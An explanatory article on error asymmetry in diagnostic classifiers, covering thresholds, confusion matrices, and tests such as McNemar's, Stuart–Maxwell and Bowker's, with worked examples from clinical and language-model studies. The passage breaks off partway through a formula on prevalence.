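# Error asymmetry in diagnostic AI: how over-predicted diagnoses are detected and when they are unfair

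## How a diagnostic classifier makes errors

A diagnostic classifier is a computer program that takes data about a patient and returns a diagnosis. The data may be blood results, a scan or a doctor's notes, and the program may be anything from a short statistical formula to a large language model. Every such program makes mistakes, and often it makes one kind of mistake more than another. This imbalance is called an error asymmetry. For example, a classifier that has to choose between pneumonia and heart failure may label many heart failure patients as pneumonia patients, but rarely the reverse.

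A classifier can over-predict one diagnosis and still have high overall accuracy, because accuracy is the share of patients diagnosed correctly and counts every mistake equally. Doctors often prefer a program that over-predicts cancer, since missing a tumour is usually worse than ordering a scan that turns out clean. Disputes begin when the over-prediction is accidental, or when the patients affected by the mistakes are not the ones who benefit from it. Those disputes depend on how common each disease is, how much harm each mistake does, and how good the reference diagnosis is. The reference diagnosis is the one an evaluation treats as true, and it may come from an expert panel, a test result or a medical record.

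### From patient data to a label

Most classifiers compute a score, usually an estimated probability of disease, and compare it with a threshold, which the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls "a decision parameter, not a model parameter". *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. A woman whose estimate is 10% or more counts as high risk, which points to advanced rather than conservative surgery. The 10% threshold reflects a judgement that up to nine unnecessary advanced operations are acceptable for each one on a real malignancy, rather than something the model learned from its data. Clinicians from different countries have considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable.

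Moving the threshold changes a classifier's errors without changing its scores. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) applied several thresholds to one set of simulated scores for 2,000 test cases, 200 of which had the disease. At a threshold of 0.568, the classifier missed 44 sick patients and wrongly flagged 67 healthy ones. At 0.280, it missed 10 sick patients and wrongly flagged 348 healthy ones.

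A language model that answers only "high risk" shows no score or threshold, but it still applies a threshold. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, call this an "implicit default operating point". They gave four older models the records of 768 women and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the words "high" and "low" when judging diabetes risk. The prompt didn't indicate which mistake would be worse. All four models leaned toward "high". Llama-3.1-8B flagged 88% of the women recorded as having diabetes, but also 51% of the others; for Qwen-2.5-7B the figures were 98% and 72%. Adding a sentence saying that both mistakes were equally bad shifted every model's typical answer toward "low". The study used one small dataset and models that are several generations old, so its percentages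 are weak evidence about current systems. But anyone who uses a label without a score is still accepting a threshold, even if nobody chose it.

### The confusion matrix

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients arrive short of breath, and each has either pneumonia or heart failure, but not both. A classifier estimates the probability of pneumonia and outputs "pneumonia" whenever the estimate exceeds 30%. A confusion matrix shows the number of patients with each combination of reference diagnosis (rows) and predicted diagnosis (columns).

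| Reference diagnosis | Predicted pneumonia | Predicted heart failure | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pneumonia | 240 | 10 | 250 |
| Heart failure | 90 | 660 | 750 |
| Total | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |

If pneumonia is the "positive" diagnosis, the 240 correctly labeled pneumonia patients are true positives and the 660 correctly labeled heart failure patients are true negatives. The 90 heart failure patients labeled with pneumonia are false positives, and the 10 pneumonia patients the classifier missed are false negatives. These names depend on which diagnosis is called positive. Each false positive for pneumonia is also a missed case of heart failure, so if heart failure were the positive diagnosis, the names would swap, but every patient would stay in the same cell.

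The basic rates all come from this table:

- **Prevalence** is the share of patients who have the disease: 250 of 1,000, or 25%.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of patients with pneumonia whom the classifier flags: 240 of 250, or 96%. The other 4% is the **false negative rate**.
- **Specificity** is the share of patients without pneumonia whom the classifier does not flag: 660 of 750, or 88%. The other 12% is the **false positive rate**.
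- **Positive predictive value** is the share of pneumonia labels that are right: 240 of 330, or about 73%.
- **Accuracy** is the share of all patients with the right label: 900 of 1,000, or 90%.

The false positive rate is easily confused with the share of positive labels that are wrong. In this table they are 12% and 27%, and both describe the same 90 patients. The 12% is their share of everyone who has heart failure, and the 27% is their share of everyone the classifier labelled as having pneumonia. A doctor interpreting a positive result needs the 27%, but that figure may not apply in other clinics, because it changes with prevalence even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, note that in studies submitted for regulatory approval, commonly about half the patients have the disease. The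 positive predictive value, which is the share of positive labels that are correct, will be much higher in such a study than in a clinic where the disease is rare.

The bottom row of the table shows that the classifier over-predicts pneumonia, meaning that it assigns the diagnosis to more patients than have it according to the reference diagnosis. It predicts pneumonia 330 times, but only 250 patients have it. The surplus of 80 is the 90 false positives minus the 10 false negatives.

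### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

If the threshold for predicting pneumonia rises from 30% to 70% and the scores stay the same, patients with scores in between switch from "pneumonia" to "heart failure". Suppose there are 150 such patients, 75 with pneumonia and 75 with heart failure. The 75 with pneumonia are now labeled incorrectly and the 75 with heart failure are now labeled correctly, so the classifier's accuracy does not change.

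| | Threshold 30% | Threshold 70% |
|---|---:|---:|
| False positives | 90 | 15 |
| False negatives | 10 | 85 |
| Pneumonia labels (250 patients have it) | 330 | 180 |
| Sensitivity | 96% | 66% |
| Specificity | 88% | 98% |
| Positive predictive value | 73% | 92% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

A hospital that saw only the last row would have no reason to prefer either version, even though one misses 10 cases of pneumonia and the other misses 85.

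When a disease is rare, a useless rule can have higher accuracy than a model that detects most cases. Baygin and colleagues constructed an example with 10,000 cases, in which 100 people had the disease. A rule that always predicts "no disease" is right 99% of the time but detects none of the 100. A screening model that detected 80 of them, with 495 false positives, had an accuracy of only 94.9%.

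A classifier's risk scores are calibrated if, among patients given a risk of 20%, about 20% have the disease, and likewise at every other level of risk. Calibration measures whether these probabilities are right, separately from the confusion matrix, which counts the correct and incorrect labels that result from applying a threshold to them.

Overestimating risk and over-predicting a diagnosis can each occur without the other. The invented pneumonia score could be perfectly calibrated and still yield both columns of the table above. When Van Calster and colleagues examined ADNEX in 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, the model's probabilities were too low on average, with 23% more malignancies than the probabilities added up to. Yet at the 10% threshold it labelled 578 women as high risk, including 164 of the 460 with benign tumours. It identified 414 of the malignancies and missed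 20. The model therefore underestimated the risk and over-predicted the disease in the same group of patients. The low threshold caused this over-prediction by design. Correcting the probabilities upward raised sensitivity and lowered specificity, so better calibration left more women with benign tumours above the threshold.

### Two meanings of "bias"

Writers use "bias" for two different problems, one of which is a tendency to favor a diagnosis. In *Techniques to Deal with Off-Diagonal Elements in Confusion Matrices*, Barranco-Chamorro and Carrillo-García (2021) ask the general question of whether confusing A with B is as common as confusing B with A. Formal tests exist for this, since a small surplus in one direction may be chance. Similarly, *On the Normalization of Confusion Matrices* (2025) uses "distribution bias" for errors that come from an imbalance of classes in the predictions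 or in the test set.

*SUP-MIMIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a "healthy prediction bias" of this kind in 13 language models. Each model was given measurements from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care and asked whether the patient had a particular diagnosis. "Healthy" here means only that the patient did not have that diagnosis. The models recognised between 23% and 50% of the patients who had it, and correctly ruled it out for between 69% and 85% of those who did not. The gap was at least 30 percentage points in every model. Some of it may come from the study design, because the reference diagnoses were codes for the whole stay, and an illness that appeared on the third day might not show in the first day's measurements. But part of it came from the cut-off on the models' confidence, since lowering this from 0.5 to between 0.43 and 0.48 raised the share of sick patients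 recognised by 10 to 15 points. The bias is also opposite to the one that Liu and colleagues found for diabetes, which is some reason to doubt that language models have a fixed tendency to over-predict or under-predict diagnoses.

The other problem called bias is that a classifier's mistakes may fall more heavily on some groups of patients, such as women or one ethnic group, than on others. Klontzas and colleagues recommend checking performance in "clinically meaningful or vulnerable subgroups" for this reason. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 checklist for clinicians, also includes subgroup performance among its questions, and tells the reader to find out who bears the consequences of false positives and false negatives.

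A classifier can treat groups differently without leaning toward one diagnosis overall, and vice versa. Suppose half of the 1,000 breathless patients are men and half are women, with 125 cases of pneumonia in each half. Among the men, a classifier mistakes 40 cases of heart failure for pneumonia and misses 10 cases of pneumonia. Among the women, it makes 10 false positives and 40 false negatives. The full table shows no lean, because it has 50 errors of each type and 250 predictions of pneumonia for 250 cases. But the classifier detects 92% of the pneumonia in men and only 68% in women. The version with the 30% threshold might instead make 45 false positives and 5 false negatives in each sex, so it would lean heavily toward pneumonia but treat men and women alike. Researchers have several competing criteria for fairness between groups, and none of them can be checked from a single table that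 pools everybody.

### False positives and overdiagnosis

In medicine "overdiagnosis" has a narrower meaning than the word suggests. Piessens, Van den Bruel and colleagues (2025), in *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening*, define it as the detection of an abnormality that would never have harmed the person had it stayed undiscovered. The disease is real. A screening programme finds a small, slow cancer in someone who would have died of something else decades later without ever noticing it, and that person now faces surgery, side effects and worry with nothing to gain. (Experts still argue over the edges of the definition, for instance whether it should include any diagnosis that does more harm than good.)

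The Lown Institute's *What exactly do we mean by overdiagnosis?*, which summarises an article by Louise Davies and colleagues, uses the biopsy result to distinguish false positives from overdiagnosis. The biopsy shows no cancer after a false positive, but it confirms the cancer in a case of overdiagnosis.

In a confusion matrix whose reference diagnosis is a biopsy, an overdiagnosed patient is a true positive. A classifier that got better at finding harmless cancers would gain sensitivity, and those overdiagnoses would not count as errors. A 2026 review of thyroid cancer, *Beyond Overdiagnosis*, cites an estimate that overdiagnosis may account for almost half of cases in men and more than 80% in women in regions with ample medical resources.

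Some papers use "overdiagnosis" both for false positives and in its medical sense, the detection of real disease that would never have caused harm. *Lost in digitization*, a 2022 review of digital pathology, gives the example of a breast biopsy that a pathologist reads as ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, when the cells are merely atypical. By the narrower medical definition, this is a misreading and a false positive for carcinoma. The same passage then discusses cancers with a high risk of overdiagnosis through screening, which is the medical sense. A paper's method usually shows which one it measured. Comparing each patient's label with a reference diagnosis identifies false positives. Overdiagnosis in the medical sense, as Piessens and colleagues explain, happens to individuals but can be seen only in whole populations, and estimating it takes years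 of follow-up and reliable disease registers.

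## Tests for whether one diagnosis is predicted too often

The simplest measure of over-prediction is the number of predicted cases divided by the number of actual cases. A value above 1 means over-prediction and a value below 1 means under-prediction. For the pneumonia classifier with the 30% threshold, the ratio is 330/250 = 1.32. *Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning* (Cunningham and Delany, 2020) uses this ratio to measure how much a classifier over-predicts or under-predicts a class.

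Statisticians have several tests for whether a surplus of predictions is larger than chance would explain. The oldest dates from 1947, and all of them use only the confusion matrix.

### The predicted-to-actual ratio

Write TP for true positives, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives. The classifier predicts the disease TP + FP times, and TP + FN patients have it, so

ratio = (TP + FP) / (TP + FN) = 1 + (FP − FN) / (TP + FN).

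The numerator and the denominator both include the true positives, so with two diagnoses the ratio is above 1 exactly when false positives outnumber false negatives. In the example, it is 1 + (90 − 10)/250 = 1.32.

The ratio also equals sensitivity divided by positive predictive value, because both have TP as their numerator. Readers can therefore calculate it when a paper reports the two rates but not the matrix. For example, 96% divided by 73% gives 1.32 again, allowing for rounding.

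Cunningham and Delany point out that the ratio does not depend on accuracy. A classifier that diagnosed pneumonia in 250 people would get a perfect 1 even if none of them had it. The ratio also changes with the diagnosis. For heart failure it is 670/750, or 0.89, which looks milder than pneumonia's 1.32, although the same 80 patients account for both.

### McNemar's test

McNemar devised his test for paired yes-or-no data, such as a symptom recorded in the same people before and after a treatment. Barranco-Chamorro and Carrillo-García apply it to a confusion matrix by treating each patient's reference diagnosis and predicted diagnosis as a pair. They call a classifier unbiased if it errs about equally often in each direction. This definition is open to dispute as a standard of fairness, but it provides a clear hypothesis to test.

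Correctly diagnosed patients add one to both the predicted and actual totals, which leaves the difference unchanged, so the test uses only the errors. Let b be the number of false positives and c the number of false negatives. If the classifier has no lean toward over- or under-predicting the diagnosis, each error is equally likely to be of either type, and the number of false positives among the b + c errors follows a binomial distribution with probability ½. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if there is no lean.

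Suppose a classifier makes seven false positives and one false negative. If each of the eight errors were equally likely to be either type, the probability of at most one false negative would be (1 + 8)/256, or 0.035. Doubling this to test for an imbalance in either direction gives a p-value of 0.070.

For larger numbers there is a shortcut. Under the hypothesis of no lean, b has a mean of (b + c)/2 and a variance of (b + c)/4. Subtracting the mean from b and dividing by the standard deviation gives

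z = (b − c) / √(b + c),

which approximately follows the standard normal distribution. Its square, (b − c)²/(b + c), is the usual McNemar statistic, and it approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. For seven errors against one it is 36/8 = 4.5, with a p-value of 0.034.

So the same eight errors are significant at the usual 5% level by the chi-squared version of the test but not by the exact version. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found the same disagreement in data on children's airways before and after a stem cell transplant. They then compared the versions in 9,595 artificial scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs each. No scenario contained a true difference, so a test at the 5% level should have raised a false alarm at most 5% of the time. The exact test's false alarm rate averaged 2% and never exceeded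 3.7%, so the test is too cautious and will miss real differences. The chi-squared version's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never 5.4%. A compromise called the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided exact p-value (here 0.070 − 0.031 = 0.039), stayed below 5% throughout and detected real differences almost as well as the chi-squared version. Fagerland and colleagues advise against using the exact version in any situation.

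The choice of version matters mostly when errors are few. Five errors cannot be significant at the 0.05 level by the two-sided exact test, because even if all five are in the same direction, the p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625. In the pneumonia example, with 90 errors against 10, z is 8 and every version leads to the same conclusion.

### Three or more diagnoses

Most diagnostic problems have more than two possible answers. Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis, the two main forms of inflammatory bowel disease, are hard to tell apart, and doctors usually need a colonoscopy and a biopsy to distinguish them. In *Application of Artificial Intelligence Modeling Technology Based on Multi-Omics in Noninvasive Diagnosis* (2021), Huang, Zhang and Hu tried to distinguish them using stool samples. They trained a neural network on 111 measurements of small molecules and bacterial gene activity, and it classified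 67% of 199 samples correctly. Barranco-Chamorro and Carrillo-García examined its confusion matrix because the errors looked lopsided.

| Reference diagnosis | Predicted no disease | Predicted colitis | Predicted Crohn's | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No disease | 37 | 1 | 15 | 53 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 6 | 19 | 26 | 51 |
| Crohn's disease | 15 | 3 | 77 | 95 |
| Total | 58 | 23 | 118 | 199 |

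The network predicts Crohn's 118 times for 95 actual cases, a ratio of 1.24, and colitis 23 times for 51 actual cases, a ratio of 0.45. The ratio for "no disease" is 1.09.

The hypothesis to test is now marginal homogeneity, which means that the classifier predicts every diagnosis as often as it occurs. (The name refers to the totals in the margins of the table.) The Stuart–Maxwell test starts with each diagnosis's surplus, which is its column total minus its row total. Here the surpluses are +5 for no disease, −28 for colitis and +23 for Crohn's. They must add up to zero, so one is redundant, and the test gives the same result whichever one it leaves out.

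The remaining surpluses cannot simply be squared and added, because they are correlated: a colitis sample labelled "no disease" lowers one total and raises the other. The test corrects for this with a covariance matrix V. Each diagonal entry of V is the number of errors that involve a given diagnosis, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the number of confusions between two diagnoses, in both directions together. With Crohn's left out, d = (5, −28), the diagonal entries are 37 and 36, and the off-diagonal entry is −(1 + 6) = −7. The statistic is

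χ² = dᵀ V⁻¹ d = (36 × 5² + 2 × 7 × 5 × (−28) + 37 × 28²) / (37 × 36 − 7²) = 27,948 / 1,283 ≈ 21.8.

The test statistic has r − 1 degrees of freedom for r diagnoses, which is two here, and the p-value is about 0.00002. With two diagnoses, the formula reduces to the one for McNemar's test.

Bhapkar's test differs from the Stuart–Maxwell test only in how it estimates V. The Stuart–Maxwell estimate assumes no lean, while Bhapkar's allows for the lean in the data, which makes the variance smaller and the statistic larger. According to Barranco-Chamorro and Carrillo-García, Bhapkar's statistic equals S/(1 − S/n), where S is the Stuart–Maxwell statistic and n is the number of cases. For the bowel samples, this is 21.8/(1 − 21.8/199), or about 24.5. The two tests rarely lead to different conclusions unless the lean is large and the sample is small.

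Either test can show that some diagnosis is predicted too often or too rarely, but not which one. To identify it, Barranco-Chamorro and Carrillo-García compare each diagnosis with all the others pooled. The network missed 15 + 3 = 18 cases of Crohn's and wrongly assigned Crohn's to 15 + 26 = 41 samples. McNemar's test then compares 41 with 18, as before.

| Diagnosis | Missed | Wrongly assigned | Predicted/actual | Exact two-sided p |
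|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No disease | 16 | 21 | 1.09 | 0.51 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 32 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.000002 |
| Crohn's disease | 18 | 41 | 1.24 | 0.004 |

Running three tests makes it more likely that at least one will give a significant result by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, so each p-value has to be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The p-values for colitis and Crohn's are both below this threshold.

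Barranco-Chamorro and Carrillo-García report one-sided p-values, which count only splits in the direction already seen. Their value for colitis, 0.00000097, matches the one calculated from the counts. For Crohn's they report 0.0012, but the exact binomial value is 0.0019, an error that doesn't change the conclusion. A bigger objection is that a one-sided test is appropriate only when the investigator chose the direction before looking at the data, so the table above uses two-sided values.

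### Symmetry between pairs of diagnoses

The pooled comparison does not show which diagnoses the extra Crohn's labels come from. Bowker's test compares each pair of diagnoses separately. Its null hypothesis, symmetry, is that for every pair the classifier labels A as B exactly as often as it labels B as A. The test statistic is the sum of one McNemar term per pair, so with r diagnoses it has r(r − 1)/2 degrees of freedom.

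- No disease and colitis: 1 against 6, which contributes 25/7 = 3.6.
- No disease and Crohn's: 15 against 15, which contributes 0.
- Colitis and Crohn's: 26 against 3, which contributes 529/29 = 18.2.

The total is 21.8 with three degrees of freedom, and the p-value is about 0.00007. Nearly all of the total comes from confusion between colitis and Crohn's. The network labelled 26 colitis samples as Crohn's but only 3 Crohn's samples as colitis. That difference of 23 accounts for the whole surplus of Crohn's labels, because the network called as many Crohn's samples healthy as it called healthy samples Crohn's. So "the network over-predicts Crohn's" is true but a little misleading, since the network mostly mistakes colitis for Crohn's. Someone trying to repair it would look for measurements that separate those two diseases, and would gain little from making it more reluctant to predict Crohn's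 in general.

Symmetry implies marginal homogeneity. The row total for a diagnosis is the sum of its cells across the row, and if every cell equals its mirror image, that sum equals the sum down the column. The reverse holds for two diagnoses, where, as *Bayesian Estimation and Regularization Techniques in Categorical Data Analysis* (2025) notes, McNemar's test is a test of both properties at once. With three diagnoses it fails, because errors can go round in a circle:

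| Reference diagnosis | Predicted pneumonia | Predicted heart failure | Predicted asthma | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pneumonia | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Heart failure | 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Asthma | 20 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

Each disease has 100 cases and this invented classifier predicts it 100 times, so the Stuart–Maxwell statistic is zero. But when the classifier confuses two diseases, it always mistakes the same one for the other, and Bowker's statistic is 60.

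Anyone running these tests should check which one their software runs, because the homogeneity test shows whether a diagnosis is predicted too often, while Bowker's test of symmetry is for finding which diseases get mistaken for which. statsmodels' *Contingency tables*, the guide to a statistics library for Python, applies both to the eyesight of about 7,500 women, graded from 1 to 4 in each eye, and gets p-values of 0.004 for symmetry and 0.008 for homogeneity. According to the same guide, the McNemar function in the statistics language R runs Bowker's test when the table has more than two rows, although the homogeneity test is the more direct extension of McNemar's. *Visualization for Departures from Symmetry with the Power-Divergence-Type Measure* describes Bowker's test as the generalisation. Both tests reduce to McNemar's when there are two diagnoses, so McNemar's name alone doesn't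 show which one the software runs on a larger table.

Some clinical studies report both tests. *Confidence-guided integration of otoscopy videos and tympanometry for middle ear disease diagnosis* compares experts' labels with those of a neural network that saw only video of the eardrum. Bowker's test gave a p-value of 0.005, and the Stuart–Maxwell test gave 0.00002. With a hybrid model that also used tympanometry, a measurement of how the eardrum responds to air pressure, the p-values rose to 0.75 and 0.31. The tendency to over-predict some diagnoses probably shrank, but the sample was modest, so the large p-values are only weak evidence that it disappeared.

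### Estimating each confusion

A test assesses the whole table or one diagnosis, but a doctor may want to know how often colitis is misdiagnosed as Crohn's. The obvious estimate is 26 of 51, or 51%. Barranco-Chamorro and Carrillo-García measure its uncertainty with Bayesian methods, which start from a range of plausible values and revise it as data arrive.

The analysis treats each row of the matrix separately. Each colitis sample receives one of three labels, with unknown probabilities that add up to 1. A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over sets of proportions like these. The starting point is Dirichlet(1, 1, 1), under which every combination is equally plausible. Adding the row's counts of 6, 19 and 26 to these parameters gives the revised distribution, Dirichlet(7, 20, 27). The average value for each probability is its parameter divided by the sum of all three, so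 the average for colitis labelled as Crohn's is 27/54, or 50%. Starting with Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) is equivalent to adding one imaginary sample to every cell, so even an empty cell gives an estimate above zero.

For colitis labelled as Crohn's, the 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true probability with 95% probability, given the starting assumptions) runs from 37% to 63%. For Crohn's labelled as colitis, the estimate is 4%, with an interval from 1% to 9%. These intervals are far apart, which agrees with Bowker's test and also shows the size of the difference. The same calculation estimates that the network labelled 29% of the samples without disease as Crohn's. The tests did not reveal this error rate, and they found no significant lean for "no disease".

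The revised distribution can be the starting point for analysing results from a second, independent set of patients. Barranco-Chamorro and Carrillo-García do this with a second matrix, and the estimates become more precise. Pooling the results this way makes sense only if neither the classifier nor the mix of patients has changed between the two sets.

### Several ratings from one patient

All the p-values so far assume that errors are independent, like separate coin tosses, but in clinical data they often aren't. For *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) recorded psychiatrists' interviews with 101 people receiving cancer care. During each interview, the psychiatrist rated 39 items, such as symptoms of depression, from 0 to 3, with 2 or more counted as clinically significant. Three language models, all now old, then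 rated the same items from the transcript. The models were instructed to choose the lower score when the evidence was unclear, but all three overestimated more often than they underestimated.

| Model | Overestimates | Underestimates | Predicted/actual | p if errors were independent | p by patient |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 142 | 106 | 1.05 | 0.026 | 0.15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 211 | 90 | 1.16 | below 0.000001 | below 0.001 |
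| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 225 | 130 | 1.13 | below 0.000001 | 0.002 |

The fifth column shows the results of an exact binomial test on the errors. By that test, GPT-4o tends to overestimate distress, as it did in 142 of its 248 errors. But the 3,931 ratings came from only 101 people. If a patient describes everything in dramatic terms, a model may overestimate that patient's distress on ten items, and the binomial test treats those as ten independent errors.

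In an extreme case, 20 patients have five errors each, and all of a patient's errors go the same way, upward for 13 patients and downward for 7. If each error is counted separately, the split is 65 to 35, so McNemar's statistic is 30²/100 = 9 and the p-value is 0.003. But the data contain only 20 independent observations, which split 13 to 7, so the statistic should be 6²/20 = 1.8, with a p-value of 0.18.

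Real data lie between complete dependence and none. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, which compared patients' answers to several questions with their relatives' answers, uses an adjusted statistic by Durkalski and colleagues. For each patient, the number of errors in one direction minus the number in the other is divided by the number of ratings. These figures are added over all patients, and the square of the total is divided by the sum of the squared figures. In the invented example this gives 1.8, as it should.

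Kim and colleagues avoided the problem differently, by counting the clinically significant symptoms in each patient, once by the psychiatrist's ratings and once by the model's. They compared the two counts with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired values. The last column shows the results. The lean remains significant for Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 but not for GPT-4o. Not all of that change comes from grouping the ratings by patient, since the Wilcoxon test weighs the data differently and Kim and colleagues also corrected for testing several models. But GPT-4o's McNemar result was already fragile. The statistic is 36²/248 = 5.2, and the 5% level requires 3.84, so a 36% increase in the variance would have made the result non-significant. For Claude 3.5, the variance would have had to be nearly 13 times as large.

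GPT-4o's apparent tendency to err in one direction is also doubtful because its clear errors were almost evenly divided. A psychiatrist reviewed every disagreement and judged that in 97 of GPT-4o's 248, the transcript was too ambiguous to say who was right. Of the rest, 73 were overestimates and 78 were underestimates. Claude 3.5's clear errors were still uneven, with 145 overestimates and 68 underestimates.

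The bowel disease matrix has the same weakness, which Barranco-Chamorro and Carrillo-García do not mention. Its 199 cases are stool samples, and Huang and colleagues took 155 of them from 76 people. If repeat samples from one person tend to be misread in the same way, the p-values above are too small. If the errors carried only half as much information as their number suggests, the shortage of colitis predictions would still be clear, with a p-value of about 0.001, but the p-value for Crohn's would be about 0.03, which is above the Bonferroni threshold.

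### Opposite errors can cancel

A classifier can pass all of these tests and still strongly over-predict one diagnosis within a subgroup. In the earlier example of breathless men and women, the classifier over-predicted opposite diagnoses in the two sexes, but the errors totaled 50 of each type, so McNemar's statistic is zero.

With several diagnoses, errors toward and away from one diagnosis can cancel out even when they involve different alternatives. Barranco-Chamorro and Carrillo-García also tested a program that sorted 500 books into ten genres. It often labeled horror novels as mystery, fantasy or children's books, but it labeled a similar number of comedies and adventure stories as horror, so the one-versus-rest test detected no imbalance for horror. Bowker's test is better suited to such cases because it compares the errors in each direction separately for each pair of categories.

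This test doesn't help when opposite causes act within the same pair, as they did in the Korean interviews. When Gemini 2.5 misapplied the severity criteria, it overestimated 81 times and underestimated 13 times. When it misread indirect emotional cues, it overestimated 17 times and underestimated 71 times. The combined errors lean moderately toward overestimation, which describes neither problem well. The psychiatrist separated the two causes by reviewing individual errors, which no calculation on the confusion matrix could have done.

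### The size of the lean

A p-value depends on the number of errors as well as on how unevenly they split. Suppose a classifier makes 5,100 false positives and 4,900 false negatives in a population where 50,000 people have the disease. McNemar's test gives a p-value just under 0.05, but the classifier predicts the disease only 0.4% too often, too small an excess to matter to most people. The earlier example of seven errors against one gave a similar p-value with a far more uneven split. McNemar's test also doesn't use the number of correct diagnoses, so 90 errors against 10 give the same p-value among 1,000 patients as among a million.

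The predicted-to-actual ratio, or the share of errors that go one way, is therefore worth reporting with an interval. For Crohn's, 41 of 59 errors (69%) were wrong assignments of that diagnosis, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 80% if the samples are treated as independent. In some studies the imbalance is obvious without a test. In *Classification Performance of General-Purpose Multimodal AI Chatbots Versus Expert Radiologists*, chatbots classified 114 impacted wisdom teeth by angle. Experts judged 28 of them mesioangular, or tilted toward the neighbouring tooth, but four of the chatbots gave that label to between 105 and 111, nearly four times the experts' count. The Stuart–Maxwell test was significant for every chatbot, which added little to the raw counts. In *Trajectory-aware risk stratification of oral lichen planus*, a language model graded patients' risk as low, moderate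 or high, and 70 of its 71 errors were too low.

A table with many diagnoses needs a summary of its pairwise confusions as well. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, divide every row by its total, so that they compare rates instead of counts, and then calculate three figures:

- **Breadth** is the share of pairs in which the two confusion rates differ at all.
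- **Strength** is the average difference among those pairs.
- **Overall asymmetry** compares the differences between mirror-image cells with the size of the errors themselves, taking the square root of the sum of squares in each case. It runs from 0, when every pair is balanced, to about 1.41, when every confusion goes one way.

One study compared people with neural networks at sorting distorted photographs into 16 categories. People's errors were asymmetric in 71% of category pairs, but the average difference was only 4 percentage points. The networks' errors were asymmetric in 54% of pairs, with an average difference of 14 points, because the networks tended to assign many kinds of image to a few categories. Some networks trained on distorted images matched people on overall asymmetry, but their errors were spread over fewer pairs, which a single overall score would have hidden.

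For the bowel samples, the strength is 23 percentage points and the overall asymmetry is 1.16. The confusion of colitis with Crohn's drives both. The breadth is 100%, which means little because two rates estimated from a few dozen samples are almost never exactly equal. It even includes the pair that was perfectly balanced in Bowker's test, because the 15 errors in each direction came from 53 samples without disease and 95 Crohn's samples, so the rates differ.

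### Comparing two classifiers

Most medical papers that mention McNemar's test use it for something other than detecting over-prediction. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating clinical AI, lists comparing two classifiers on the same dataset among its typical uses. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Versus Musculoskeletal Radiologists*, for example, used it to compare how accurately a program and a radiologist found foot and ankle fractures. The arithmetic is the same, but here b is the number of patients whom only the first reader got right, and c is the number whom only the second got right. A significant result means that one reader is more accurate than the other, but it doesn't show whether either over-predicts fractures.

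Comparing two classifiers with each other can give a very different result from testing each against the reference diagnosis. The two versions of the pneumonia classifier are equally accurate, and each correctly diagnoses 75 patients whom the other gets wrong, so comparing them gives a statistic of zero and a p-value of 1. Tested against the reference diagnosis, both versions have a highly significant lean, in opposite directions.

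## Unequal error counts, unequal error rates and prevalence

McNemar's and Bowker's tests detect a count asymmetry, in which a classifier labels more A patients as B than B patients as A. In a rate asymmetry, the share of A patients labelled B differs from the share of B patients labelled A. Because one disease is usually more common, a classifier can have either asymmetry without the other.

The bowel disease network confused Crohn's with no disease 15 times in each direction, but the error rates were 28% for samples without disease and 16% for the more numerous Crohn's samples. (With so few samples the gap could still be chance. An ordinary comparison of two proportions gives a p-value of 0.07.)

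Error counts determine whether a clinic ends up with too many Crohn's diagnoses, while error rates describe the risk of misdiagnosis for a person who has a given disease, or none. Papers don't always make clear which they mean. Barranco-Chamorro and Carrillo-García's definition of an unbiased classifier refers to "the same relative frequency in every direction", which sounds like it means rates, but all their tests compare counts.

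### One classifier at four prevalences

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and 1,000 patients take the test.

| Prevalence | True positives | False negatives | False positives | Predicted/actual | Positive predictive value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 720 | 80 | 20 | 0.93 | 97% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 90% |
| 20% | 180 | 20 | 80 | 1.30 | 69% |
| 5% | 45 | 5 | 95 | 2.80 | 32% |

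The two error rates are equal in every row, at 10%. At a prevalence of 50%, the error counts are also equal. At 5%, the classifier predicts the disease 2.8 times as often as it occurs, and false positives outnumber false negatives 19 to 1, only because there are 19 people without the disease for each person who has it.

If π is the prevalence, then

predicted/actual = sensitivity + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)/π.

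Setting this to 1 gives the only prevalence at which the two kinds of error are equally numerous:

π* = (1 − specificity) / [(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − specificity)].

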